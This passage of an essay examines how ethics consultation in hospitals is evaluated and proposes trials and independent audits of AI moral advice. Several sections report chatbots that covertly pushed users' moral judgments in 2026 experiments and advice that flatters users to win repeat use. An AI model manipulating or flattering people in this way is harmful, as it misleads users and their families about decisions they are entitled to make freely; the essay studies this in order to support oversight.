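The Cochrane reviewers searched for trials up to September 2018 and found these four. The reviewers count 1,165 patients, although their mortality figures cover only 1,062. They had chosen four main outcomes in advance: decisional conflict (how torn people feel about a decision), moral distress, patients' involvement in decisions, and quality of life. No trial measured any of these directly, but the reviewers treated Chen and colleagues' measure of consensus as indirect evidence about decisional conflict. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and concluded that nobody can yet say whether ethics consultation works.

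*Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a review of other reviews, is more favorable, citing moderate to high quality evidence that ethics consultation shortens intensive care by 1.21 days without affecting mortality. Cochrane's rating seems more accurate. Only one of the four trial reports describes how the random assignments were generated, and two omit outcomes that were measured. Andereck and colleagues registered three outcomes in advance but used eleven, so it is hard to know which they would have emphasized if the results had been different.

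Newer studies have not changed the overall findings much. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, randomized nine wards at a Swedish university hospital. On five of them, staff met monthly for six months to discuss an ethically difficult situation from their own work. At the end, moral distress was almost the same in both groups (67 and 66 out of 432), but it was already low at the start. The discussion groups rated the ethical climate of their wards higher, at 44 out of 60 compared with 37. This result is less certain than it looks, because only 58 people completed all three surveys and the analysis appears to treat them as independent although whole wards were randomized. The trial did not measure effects on patients.

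A hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, has required an ethics consultation since 2013 whenever anyone asks to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,150 patients under this policy. For those with neurological conditions, the average hospital stay fell from 30 days in 2013–2014 to 23 days in 2018–2020, and time on a ventilator fell from 22 days to 15. Every patient had a consultation, so the study had no comparison group. The shorter stays could equally be due to better intensive care, or to doctors and families getting used to Taiwan's 2013 changes to its palliative care law.

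Lin and colleagues' data also suggest why researchers rarely check whether treatment matched patients' wishes. About 4% of the patients had an advance directive, and 22% had expressed wishes about end-of-life care. For most of the others, the researchers had no direct statement to compare with the treatment.

### Outcomes that all sides could accept

Ethics consultation can have a measurable good outcome. One candidate is care that fits the patient's enduring values, which Bell and colleagues count among the more defensible outcomes. A family that wants everything done and a doctor who thinks treatment is futile can both accept this goal, even if they disagree about what the patient would want. Care fails by this measure if a patient who wanted treatment loses it, or if a patient who refused treatment gets it anyway.

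The Cochrane reviewers similarly suggest that future trials combine the care patients receive at the end of life with their documented wishes, as trials of advance care planning have already done. It will often be too late to ask patients about their wishes in an intensive care unit, so researchers would do better to recruit them earlier, while they can still speak for themselves. Researchers should also ask more than once, because a wish expressed only on a very bad day may not last.

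Bell and colleagues also want the field to develop a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that researchers agree to measure in every trial at a minimum. The four trials in the Cochrane review used 41 outcomes between them, and the reviewers could pool only mortality and treatment costs. If every trial had recorded whether patients received the care they wanted, there would now be an estimate from more than a thousand patients. A core set also makes it harder for researchers to measure many outcomes and emphasize whichever turned out well.

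Experts on ethics services could agree on a core set of outcomes even though they have not agreed on goals. The set only has to contain the outcomes that everyone wants to know about, and it can include some that matter to different people. For example, a hospital may care about length of stay, and patients may care about whether anyone listened to them.

A better objection is that no single set of measures would suit every kind of ethics service. In *Do we understand the intervention?*, Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019) compare Andereck and colleagues' ethicist with moral case deliberation among staff. The ethicist tries to prevent or settle a conflict about a particular patient. Deliberation is meant to make staff more aware of the moral issues in their daily work, so it could succeed completely without shortening anyone's hospital stay. Schildmann and colleagues call ethics services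 complex interventions, unlike an insulin injection, whose mechanism doctors understand well. They recommend working out how a service is supposed to help before deciding what to measure.

AI moral advice needs the same preparation. A chatbot's advice to the son could help by informing him, prompting him to ask his mother what she wants, or calming him down before he visits her. Each of these effects would show up in a different measurement.

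### How AI advice changes moral judgments

There is more experimental evidence on how AI moral advice affects people than on how ethics consultants do, although nearly all of it measures people's judgments rather than effects on their lives. In the best-known early experiment, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT's moral advice was highly inconsistent but influenced people even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The experiment had 767 participants, according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement* by bidt, a Bavarian digital research institute. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of them said the advice had not influenced their answers. In a later experiment, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT advised against sacrificing one life to save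 five, and its advice influenced people whether or not it gave an argument.

Those experiments tested people right after they read the advice. Two experiments from April 2026 also tested them about two weeks later.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, and the other was utilitarian, favoring whatever produces the most well-being overall. The 124 participants first answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered alone once more. The researchers estimated people's leanings toward rules and toward outcomes separately, so one could rise without the other falling. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged.

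The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally large:

| Leaning | Right after the discussions | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toward rules (higher with the rule-based chatbot) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Toward outcomes (higher with the utilitarian chatbot) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but the difference in how far participants leaned toward rules shrank by about 40%. They also used the same 20 dilemmas at every session, so some participants may have remembered their earlier decisions rather than changed their principles. New dilemmas at the last session would have helped to distinguish these explanations. In a second experiment, the chatbots' influence carried over to people's views on contentious public policies, which suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation.

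Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Average ratings of the acts it defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts it condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

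The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle, which weakens the design because extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations might not reveal this drift, since their average rating was already near the middle and changes in high and low ratings could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that ruled out drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction of the push at random would have been more convincing. Their claim that the effect grew over the two weeks is also doubtful, because ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation.

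Participants liked the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the manipulation, but someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a change in someone's moral judgment will change what they do about it.

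In the 2026 experiments, the researchers had instructed the chatbots to push in one direction, so the results are better evidence of what AI advice can do than of what it usually does. They also don't show whether the influence was good. Whether becoming more utilitarian is an improvement depends on one's moral theory, just as the value of a shorter stay in intensive care depends on the patient. Nobody measured the effect on anyone other than the participants. The experiments on flattering advice came closer, because participants wrote to someone they had been in a real conflict with, but the researchers didn't ask that person how things turned out.

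### A feasible trial

A trial of AI moral advice could avoid many of these problems by recruiting two people for every conversation: a seriously ill parent and an adult child who is unsure or disagrees about an upcoming decision on the parent's care. The parent would need to have decision-making capacity and be likely to live for at least a year. Outpatient clinics could recruit the pairs before there is an emergency. Both people would have to consent, knowing that the child might talk to a chatbot.

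Researchers would randomly assign each pair to one of two groups. In one, the child would discuss the decision with a chatbot for as long as they like over a week. In the other, the child would get a short written guide explaining that the decision is the parent's, that the parent can change their mind, and that relatives can ask for an ethics consultation. The chatbot would have to convey the same facts, so if it did better than the guide, the conversation must have added something.

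The researchers would publish the main endpoint before enrolling anyone. Four weeks after the pair joins, an interviewer who doesn't know which group they are in asks the parent in private what they want, and separately asks the child what the parent wants. The endpoint is whether the child's answer matches the parent's. It doesn't favor more treatment or less, or require the child to approve of the parent's wish. A son who still hopes his mother will continue treatment meets the endpoint if he knows that she wants to stop.

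Suppose that 60% of children would get it right with the guide and 75% with the chatbot. The researchers would need about 150 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But some people given the guide will ask a chatbot anyway, much as 28% of the usual care group in Schneiderman's trial had a consultation. If a quarter of the guide group do this, and a tenth of the chatbot group never use theirs, the difference shrinks from 15 points to just under 10. The researchers would then need about 350 pairs per group, and should recruit more to allow for dropouts.

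The interviewer would talk to both people again after six months, and the researchers would compare the parent's treatment with the wishes the parent had expressed in private. Parents who had died would stay in the analysis. The researchers would count a mother's care as matching her wishes if she refused further treatment and died a week later, but not if her family kept her on a ventilator she had refused, even if she lived.

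Four things would count as harm:

- The parent says in private that the child pressured them.
- The child is confident about what the parent wants, and wrong.
- The parent receives treatment they refused, or doesn't receive treatment they wanted and doctors were willing to give.
- Either of them is still seriously distressed about the decision after six months.

Distress during the first weeks shouldn't count as harm by itself, because these conversations are hard. In Schneiderman's two trials, 29% of relatives found the ethics consultation stressful, and most of them also found it helpful. A change of mind by the parent shouldn't count as harm either, unless they also report pressure. An independent committee would review the private interviews as they came in and could stop the trial if pressure were clearly more common in the chatbot group.

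The trial could miss some of the chatbot's effects. With 350 pairs per group, it could detect a rise in reported pressure from 10% to about 17%, but would probably miss a rise to 12%, which would still affect many families if millions of people used the chatbot. Asking parents what they want may prompt them to tell their children, which would help both groups and make the chatbot's contribution harder to measure. A son who wants to wear his mother down in secret is unlikely to sign up with her for a study, so researchers would still need simulated conversations to learn how the chatbot responds to people like him.

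### When to measure outcomes

Outcome measures are a poor choice for routine audits of AI moral advice. A trial like this one would take a year or more, and the company might replace the model before the results came out. The hospital trials also give reason to be wary of endpoints chosen for convenience. An auditor who counted how many users changed their minds, or measured how quickly families reached a decision, could reward a chatbot for being pushy.

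An occasional trial would still be worthwhile, partly to find out whether the cheaper simulated tests measure anything that matters. Researchers could give one group of families a chatbot that reliably asked for missing facts in simulated conversations, and another group a version that asked less often but otherwise met the same minimum standard. If more children in the first group learn what their parents want, auditors have good reason to keep testing for those questions. If the two groups do equally well, the simulated test may measure a habit that makes little difference to families.

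Trials of this kind are easier to run with chatbots than with consultants, because a chatbot can give every family in a group the same version of the advice and keep the same approach throughout the trial. Before starting, researchers should agree on a small core set of outcomes, including at least one reported by someone other than the user. A hospital that deploys its own system has less reason to delay measuring outcomes, since it can already ask patients what they want and check whether they got it.

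## Who checks the advisers, and how often

A hospital can find out what patients wanted, or score its consultants' records, only if someone there has the job of doing it, and in most US hospitals nobody does. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) found that 19.1% of active ethics services had a formal process for evaluating themselves with data on their consultations. In a similar survey from around 2000, the figure was 28%.

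### Two surveys, eighteen years apart

For the later survey, the researchers drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals and looked for the person most involved in ethics work at each. Between March 2017 and September 2018, 462 of these hospitals took part and 372 answered the detailed online questions.

| | Around 2000 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals with an ethics service | 81% | 86.3% |
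| Hospitals whose service did any consultations in the past year | 63% | 74% |
| Median consultations per service per year | 3 | 3 |
| Consultations nationwide per year | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Consultants who learned under direct supervision | 41% | 40.3% |
| Consultants who learned independently | 45% | 41.3% |
| Services with a formal evaluation process | 28% | 19.1% |

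The small changes in training were not statistically significant. The national total nearly doubled while the median stayed at three, because almost all the growth was in hospitals with at least 400 beds.

If the 2000 figure, like the 2018 one, covers only active services, the share of all hospitals with an evaluated service fell from about 17.6% in 2000 (28% of 63%) to 14.1% in 2018. Newly active services can't explain that drop. More services were active in 2018, and if the new ones were mostly in small hospitals that never evaluate anything, they would lower the percentage of active services that are evaluated without changing the share of all hospitals with an evaluated service.

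These figures count hospitals, not patients. About half of major teaching hospitals had a formal evaluation process, while none of the responding hospitals with fewer than 100 beds did. Large hospitals do most consultations, so the share of patients whose consultation comes from an evaluated service is probably well above 19.1%.

The evaluations were often thin. A quarter of the services with a formal process relied entirely on their own members discussing past cases. Only 7.6% mentioned surveying participants, and 14.1% mentioned a review by an outside ethics expert. Since 19.1% of active services had a formal process, about one active service in 37 mentioned an outside review. Respondents described the process in their own words, so a few may have forgotten to mention an outside reviewer.

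An outside reviewer would have had reason to ask who is told about a consultation. In 2018, 55.1% of services required someone to notify the attending physician beforehand, but only 25.3% required someone to notify the patient or surrogate, down from 59% in 2000. ASBH's process standards call for notifying both. In the running case, most services would not require anyone to tell the dying woman about her nurse's request, though many consultants would surely tell her anyway.

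### Why so few services are evaluated

No one requires these consultants' work to be checked. No licensing board oversees ethics consultants, and Fox points out that employers and patients have no professional regulator to turn to. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to have a process for addressing ethical issues, but Wasserman, Brummett and Navin (2023) note in *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* that it doesn't require a consultation service.

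Most services also have little money. Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, report from the same survey that 71.1% of hospitals paid nobody specifically for ethics work. At the median hospital, everyone doing this work, paid or unpaid, spent a combined nine hours a week on it. The researchers doubt the pay figures because many people skipped those questions and some answers were implausible. One hospital reported that seven people each spent under an hour a week on ethics, yet also reported salary support equal to two full-time jobs. Even with the implausible answers included, 61.6% of hospitals paid nobody specifically for ethics work.

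Volunteers with a few spare hours will usually, and reasonably, spend them on the next patient rather than on reviewing the last case. In *All-Volunteer Model Risks Marginalizing Ethics* (2019), the ethicist Joseph Fins says that when money is short, ethics will be "the first thing to go". Tim Lahey, who directs clinical ethics at the University of Vermont Medical Center, adds that the work has no billing code and that its preventive effects mostly can't be counted. Services therefore need money to collect the evidence required to get funding.

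More money would not solve the problem of small caseloads. Full-time ethicists in Wasserman and colleagues' survey earned about $136,000 on average, so a hospital that hired one for three consultations a year would be paying roughly $45,000 for each, unless the ethicist also did a lot of teaching and policy work. The hospital also couldn't learn much from evaluating its cases. If one consultation in ten were seriously flawed, a reviewer who read a year's three records would have a 73% chance of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed case, the reviewer would need 29 records, which would take almost ten years to accumulate.

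The consultants don't get much practice either. The median service had seven consultants, and about four took part in each consultation, so at a hospital with three cases a year the typical consultant would take part in fewer than two.

*Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* (Fox, 2016) warned that academics from large teaching hospitals were designing reforms for hospitals like their own. The field later certified individual consultants through the HEC-C. Others had proposed accrediting whole services, as already happens with the boards that approve research on human subjects. Accreditation seems the better way to address the lack of evaluation, because an accreditor can ask whether anyone reviews a service's cases. Small hospitals would still have to pool their records with others to learn much from a review.

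### Services that built in routine review

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) made review part of ethics consultation. The Veterans Health Administration's *VHA Handbook 1004.06 IntegratedEthics* (2009) describes ECWeb, a secure database that guides consultants through the CASES steps, keeps their records and supports quality improvement. The VA had used ECWeb throughout its system since 2008, and it held records of more than 18,000 consultations when Relias Media interviewed Kenneth Berkowitz, the VA's chief of ethics consultation.

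The VA supplements the database with other checks. Evaluators can score a random sample of records with ECQAT. Staff from the national ethics center also visit hospitals and ask leaders, nurses, patients and families whether the program works as well as it appears to from its records. These visits can uncover problems that no record would show. Berkowitz gives the example of a surgeon who routinely discourages nurses from calling the ethics service. The consultations he prevents are never recorded, and those that do take place may all be excellent.

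Participants gave feedback on more than a third of consultations over five years, but most consultations received none. In over three-quarters of the evaluations, participants reported that the consultant had made recommendations and people had followed them. Berkowitz considers this strong evidence of impact, and it may be, but people can also follow bad advice.

A database can also show that the fault lies outside the ethics service. If intensive care staff keep asking for help because they discover patients' advance directives a week late, the hospital needs to find out why staff don't have them on the first day, since better consultations wouldn't fix the delay.

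All of this depends on ethicists entering their cases. The VA simplified IEWeb, the successor to ECWeb, after some ethicists stopped documenting consultations in it. Weaver, Tarzian and colleagues (2024) write that it changed from a resource for teaching the ethics process to a streamlined record of the essentials. Toby Schonfeld, who heads the VA's ethics center, says in *Ethicists Make Changes to Improve Consult Documentation* that sparse and inconsistent records leave ethicists with no reliable data to show hospital leaders.

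Comparing hospital systems is harder because each counts different things. Kelly Armstrong, an ethics director at Inova Health System, developed a shared set of codes that separates, for example, a teenager taking part in decisions about her birth plan from a surrogate making questionable choices for a dying patient. Many services would file both under informed consent. According to Relias Media's *Ethics Services Want to Know How Consult Data Compare to Other Hospitals*, researchers used the codes to compare 703 cases from two academic medical centers over two years and concluded that comparisons like this could help improve quality. Kaiser Permanente then began adopting the codes in 13 Southern California hospitals, which do around 1,200 consultations a year.

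Thomas Cunningham, a bioethics director at Kaiser, imagines two similar hospitals, one with two consultations a year and the other with eight for patients who have nobody to speak for them. The second hospital might treat more homeless patients, code its cases differently, or have an ethicist who visits intensive care more often. The difference might also be due to chance. If both hospitals had the same underlying rate, ten cases would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time, and 13 hospitals make 78 pairs in which such a gap could appear. A gap like this is a reason to look at the cases, but it doesn't show which hospital handles them better.

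Speed is easier to compare. One Catholic health system's indicators, described in Health Care Ethics USA, include the number of requests that consultants acknowledge within 24 hours and the average time from a patient's admission to the request. These are reasonable measures of access, but they don't measure the quality of the advice.

In Norway, Magelssen, Karlsen and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing clinical ethics committees as a complex intervention*, set 14 criteria for new ethics committees in four municipalities before studying how they did. Some examples:

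| Type | Criterion |
| --- | --- |
| Structure | Professionals, managers, patients and relatives can all bring cases to the committee |
| Process | The committee invites the patient or a relative to at least two case discussions |
| Process | It documents every case from the final 12 months in writing |
| Outcome | It discusses at least two cases from the services in the final 12 months |
| Outcome | The people involved say that its discussions made a difference |

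Setting criteria in advance makes it harder to declare success afterward based on whatever went well. But most of these criteria, including some listed as outcomes, measure activity, so a committee could meet nearly all of them and still give poor advice. The researchers' center also trained the committees' leaders and helped them throughout the study. That is sensible for a feasibility study, but an evaluator who helped build a service has some stake in its success.

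### When the hospital pays the consultant

Ethics consultants have a similar problem in every case they take. In Danis and colleagues' data, when hospitals paid for ethics work, the money came from the hospital or its parent system 96% of the time, so a consultant may have to tell their employer's most profitable surgeon that he is wrong.

ASBH's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (2014) lists seven responsibilities, one of which is to manage conflicts of interest and obligation. A conflict of interest exists when something like the consultant's job or income affects their judgment, or appears to. A conflict of obligation exists when the consultant has a competing duty. For example, a consultant who also directs an intensive care unit may be under pressure to shorten patients' stays.

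The code's three main remedies are avoiding the conflict, stepping aside, and disclosing it. Rosell (2016), in *TOUGH CASES*, applies them to a nurse manager who is on call for ethics when a request comes in from her own unit. She knows the patient and supervises the nurses, who are in a dispute with his family. She might step aside and let a colleague take the case.

That works because her colleague doesn't manage the unit, but it can't remove the conflict over pay, since the hospital pays the colleague too. Only disclosure is left, and the code notes that some consultants tell families at the start who employs them. If the hospital in the running case is short of intensive care beds, the patient's son may suspect that the consultant wants his mother to stop treatment for the hospital's sake. Telling him who pays the consultant is honest, but it doesn't help him work out whether he is right.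 Someone the hospital doesn't control would have to compare the advice its consultants give when beds are scarce with the advice they give when beds are available.

The code also tells consultants not to give a "stamp of approval" to practices they believe violate agreed ethical standards. *Clinical Ethics and Professional Integrity* (2023) argues that this rule raises questions its drafters haven't answered. At the least, the rule is hard for a hospital to enforce, because the hospital may be the one asking for approval.

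A profession can write good norms without anyone checking whether people follow them. ASBH's 2011 standards called for evaluation, and its 2014 code made submitting work to peer review part of competence. Yet fewer consultation services had a formal evaluation process in 2018 than in 2000.

### AI developers as author, examiner and record keeper

AI companies also have written norms. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should behave and why, and OpenAI's Model Spec does the same for its models. Both documents are public, so auditors and anyone else can compare a chatbot's advice with what its maker intended. Both also address conflicts of interest. The constitution tells Claude not to give Anthropic's interests special weight when advising people, and the Model Spec tells OpenAI's models not to treat the company's revenue as a goal.

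These rules apply to the model, but the conflict of interest is the developer's, because it decides which answers to reward in training and earns more when people come back. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received flattering advice were more willing to use the adviser again. A model could give no weight to its developer's revenue and still flatter the son, because it had been trained on users' preferences.

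The developer often runs the tests as well, and it holds the conversation logs. A hospital similarly employs the consultant and keeps the charts. But the consultant's advice is usually seen by several people, including the patient's doctors and nurses, any of whom can object. The son may be the only person who sees what the chatbot told him.

Outside auditors can already do a good deal without the company's help:

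| Evidence | Can an outsider get it? |
| --- | --- |
| The norms the developer publishes | Yes |
| Answers to test questions | Yes, in large numbers, for any model on public sale |
| The model's full reasoning | Usually only summaries, for closed models |
| The training data | Rarely |
| Real conversations | Only those that users donate, unless the company gives access |
| Complaints and the company's response | Only what the company or the user makes public |

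Flathers and colleagues collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. No hospital reviewer could collect that many from consultants. But a model may behave differently through a developer's programming interface than in the son's app, where the company can add hidden instructions and the chatbot may remember earlier conversations. Auditors should test the app too, even though that is slower.

The largest gap in outside checking is in real conversations. Anthropic's researchers worked on both of the large studies of Claude conversations described earlier, on personal guidance and on disempowerment. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering results, but outsiders can't check how it chose the samples or whether it left anything out.

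### What the law requires

No US or EU law appears to single out moral advice from AI, but laws on related subjects cover parts of it. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and generally requires companies to let people know they are talking to an AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit decisions but not personal advice. A 2025 Illinois law restricts AI therapy but exempts religious counseling and self-help materials, so it probably doesn't cover most conversations about right and wrong. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots mainly covers disclosure, suicide prevention and protecting minors.

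None of these would require anyone to check whether a chatbot helps people override a relative's refusal of treatment. General laws on consumer deception or defective products might apply after someone was harmed, but the mother would first have to discover that her son had used a chatbot.

The law doesn't regulate moral advice from friends or newspaper columnists either, so this gap is less strange than it sounds. Many people would object if a government started grading moral advice. A legal duty to allow independent audits would avoid most of that objection, because the government would only require developers to let others examine the advice, without deciding what good advice is.

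### What logs could show, and what privacy rules out

Large logs are most useful for finding rare failures. Sharma and colleagues found severe cases in fewer than one Claude conversation in a thousand. At a rate of exactly one in a thousand, an auditor who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 37% chance of seeing none. Among the roughly 60,000 requests for guidance in Anthropic's sample, the same rate would produce about 60 cases, enough to show whether most have something in common, such as a sick parent or a user who has asked the same question several times.

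An auditor could find many of them by having an AI rater search the whole log and people read everything it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would learn what the rater misses.

These conversations are also among the most private that people have. The son's includes his mother's diagnosis, her wish to stop treatment and his quarrel with his sister. He could let an auditor read it, but he can't consent for his mother or sister. European data protection law gives special protection to information about health and religious belief. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds the hospital but generally not a company whose chatbot the son uses at home, so his mother's diagnosis may have less legal protection in that conversation than in her chart.

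ASBH's code allows consultants to use case information for peer review and quality improvement, and suggests removing identifying details or changing inconsequential ones. Disguising a case this way is harder with moral advice, because small details can matter a lot. If someone changed "two weeks" to "two months" to disguise the mother's case, a reader would be judging a different request.

Asking users to donate conversations is the easiest way to respect their privacy, and researchers have done it on a small scale. But people who used a chatbot to pressure a relative are unlikely to volunteer the transcript. It would be better for auditors to work inside the company's secure systems. They would draw the sample themselves, read conversations with the names removed, and leave with only totals and invented examples. The company would exclude conversations that users had deleted or barred from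 audits, and the auditors would report how many were excluded.

### Whether routine review transfers

Routine review can also be used for AI moral advice, and it should work better there than in most hospitals because there will be enough cases to review. The main lesson from the hospital surveys is that voluntary review tends not to happen. Developers have more money than hospital ethics committees, but they also have more to lose from a bad result.

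The auditor's independence should therefore come first. The auditor should choose the test cases, keep them secret and publish the results without needing the developer's approval. If the developer pays the auditor directly and can hire a different one next year, the auditor is in the same position as the hospital's consultant. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns auditors, and auditors could disclose this funding in every report.

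The auditor should retest whenever the developer changes the model or its standing instructions. If the old version gave unacceptable advice in 4% of test conversations and the new one does so in 6%, an auditor would need about 1,900 varied conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital with three consultations a year would need about 600 years to collect that many, but simulated users could produce them in a day or so. Developers may also make unannounced changes, so the auditor should run a smaller fixed set of cases every week and do the full test if the answers change. A sample of real conversations every few months would show whether the tests still resemble what people ask.

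Serious failures also need individual review. If the son's sister finds a speech on his phone that a chatbot wrote to make their mother feel guilty, she should be able to report it even though she isn't the user. The company couldn't show her the rest of his conversation, or even confirm that it exists, but it could investigate. It should look for the same fault in other conversations, correct it, and give the auditor a new test case based on it. The auditor should then publish how many reports came in and how long the corrections took.

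A hospital that deploys its own chatbot can write most of this into the contract, including access to the logs and notice before any change to the model. It should also have an outside reviewer read a sample of the conversations, since the hospital has its own interest in how the advice turns out. Small hospitals that use the same system could share a reviewer and pool their conversations, which would give them the large sample of cases that their ethics services have never had.
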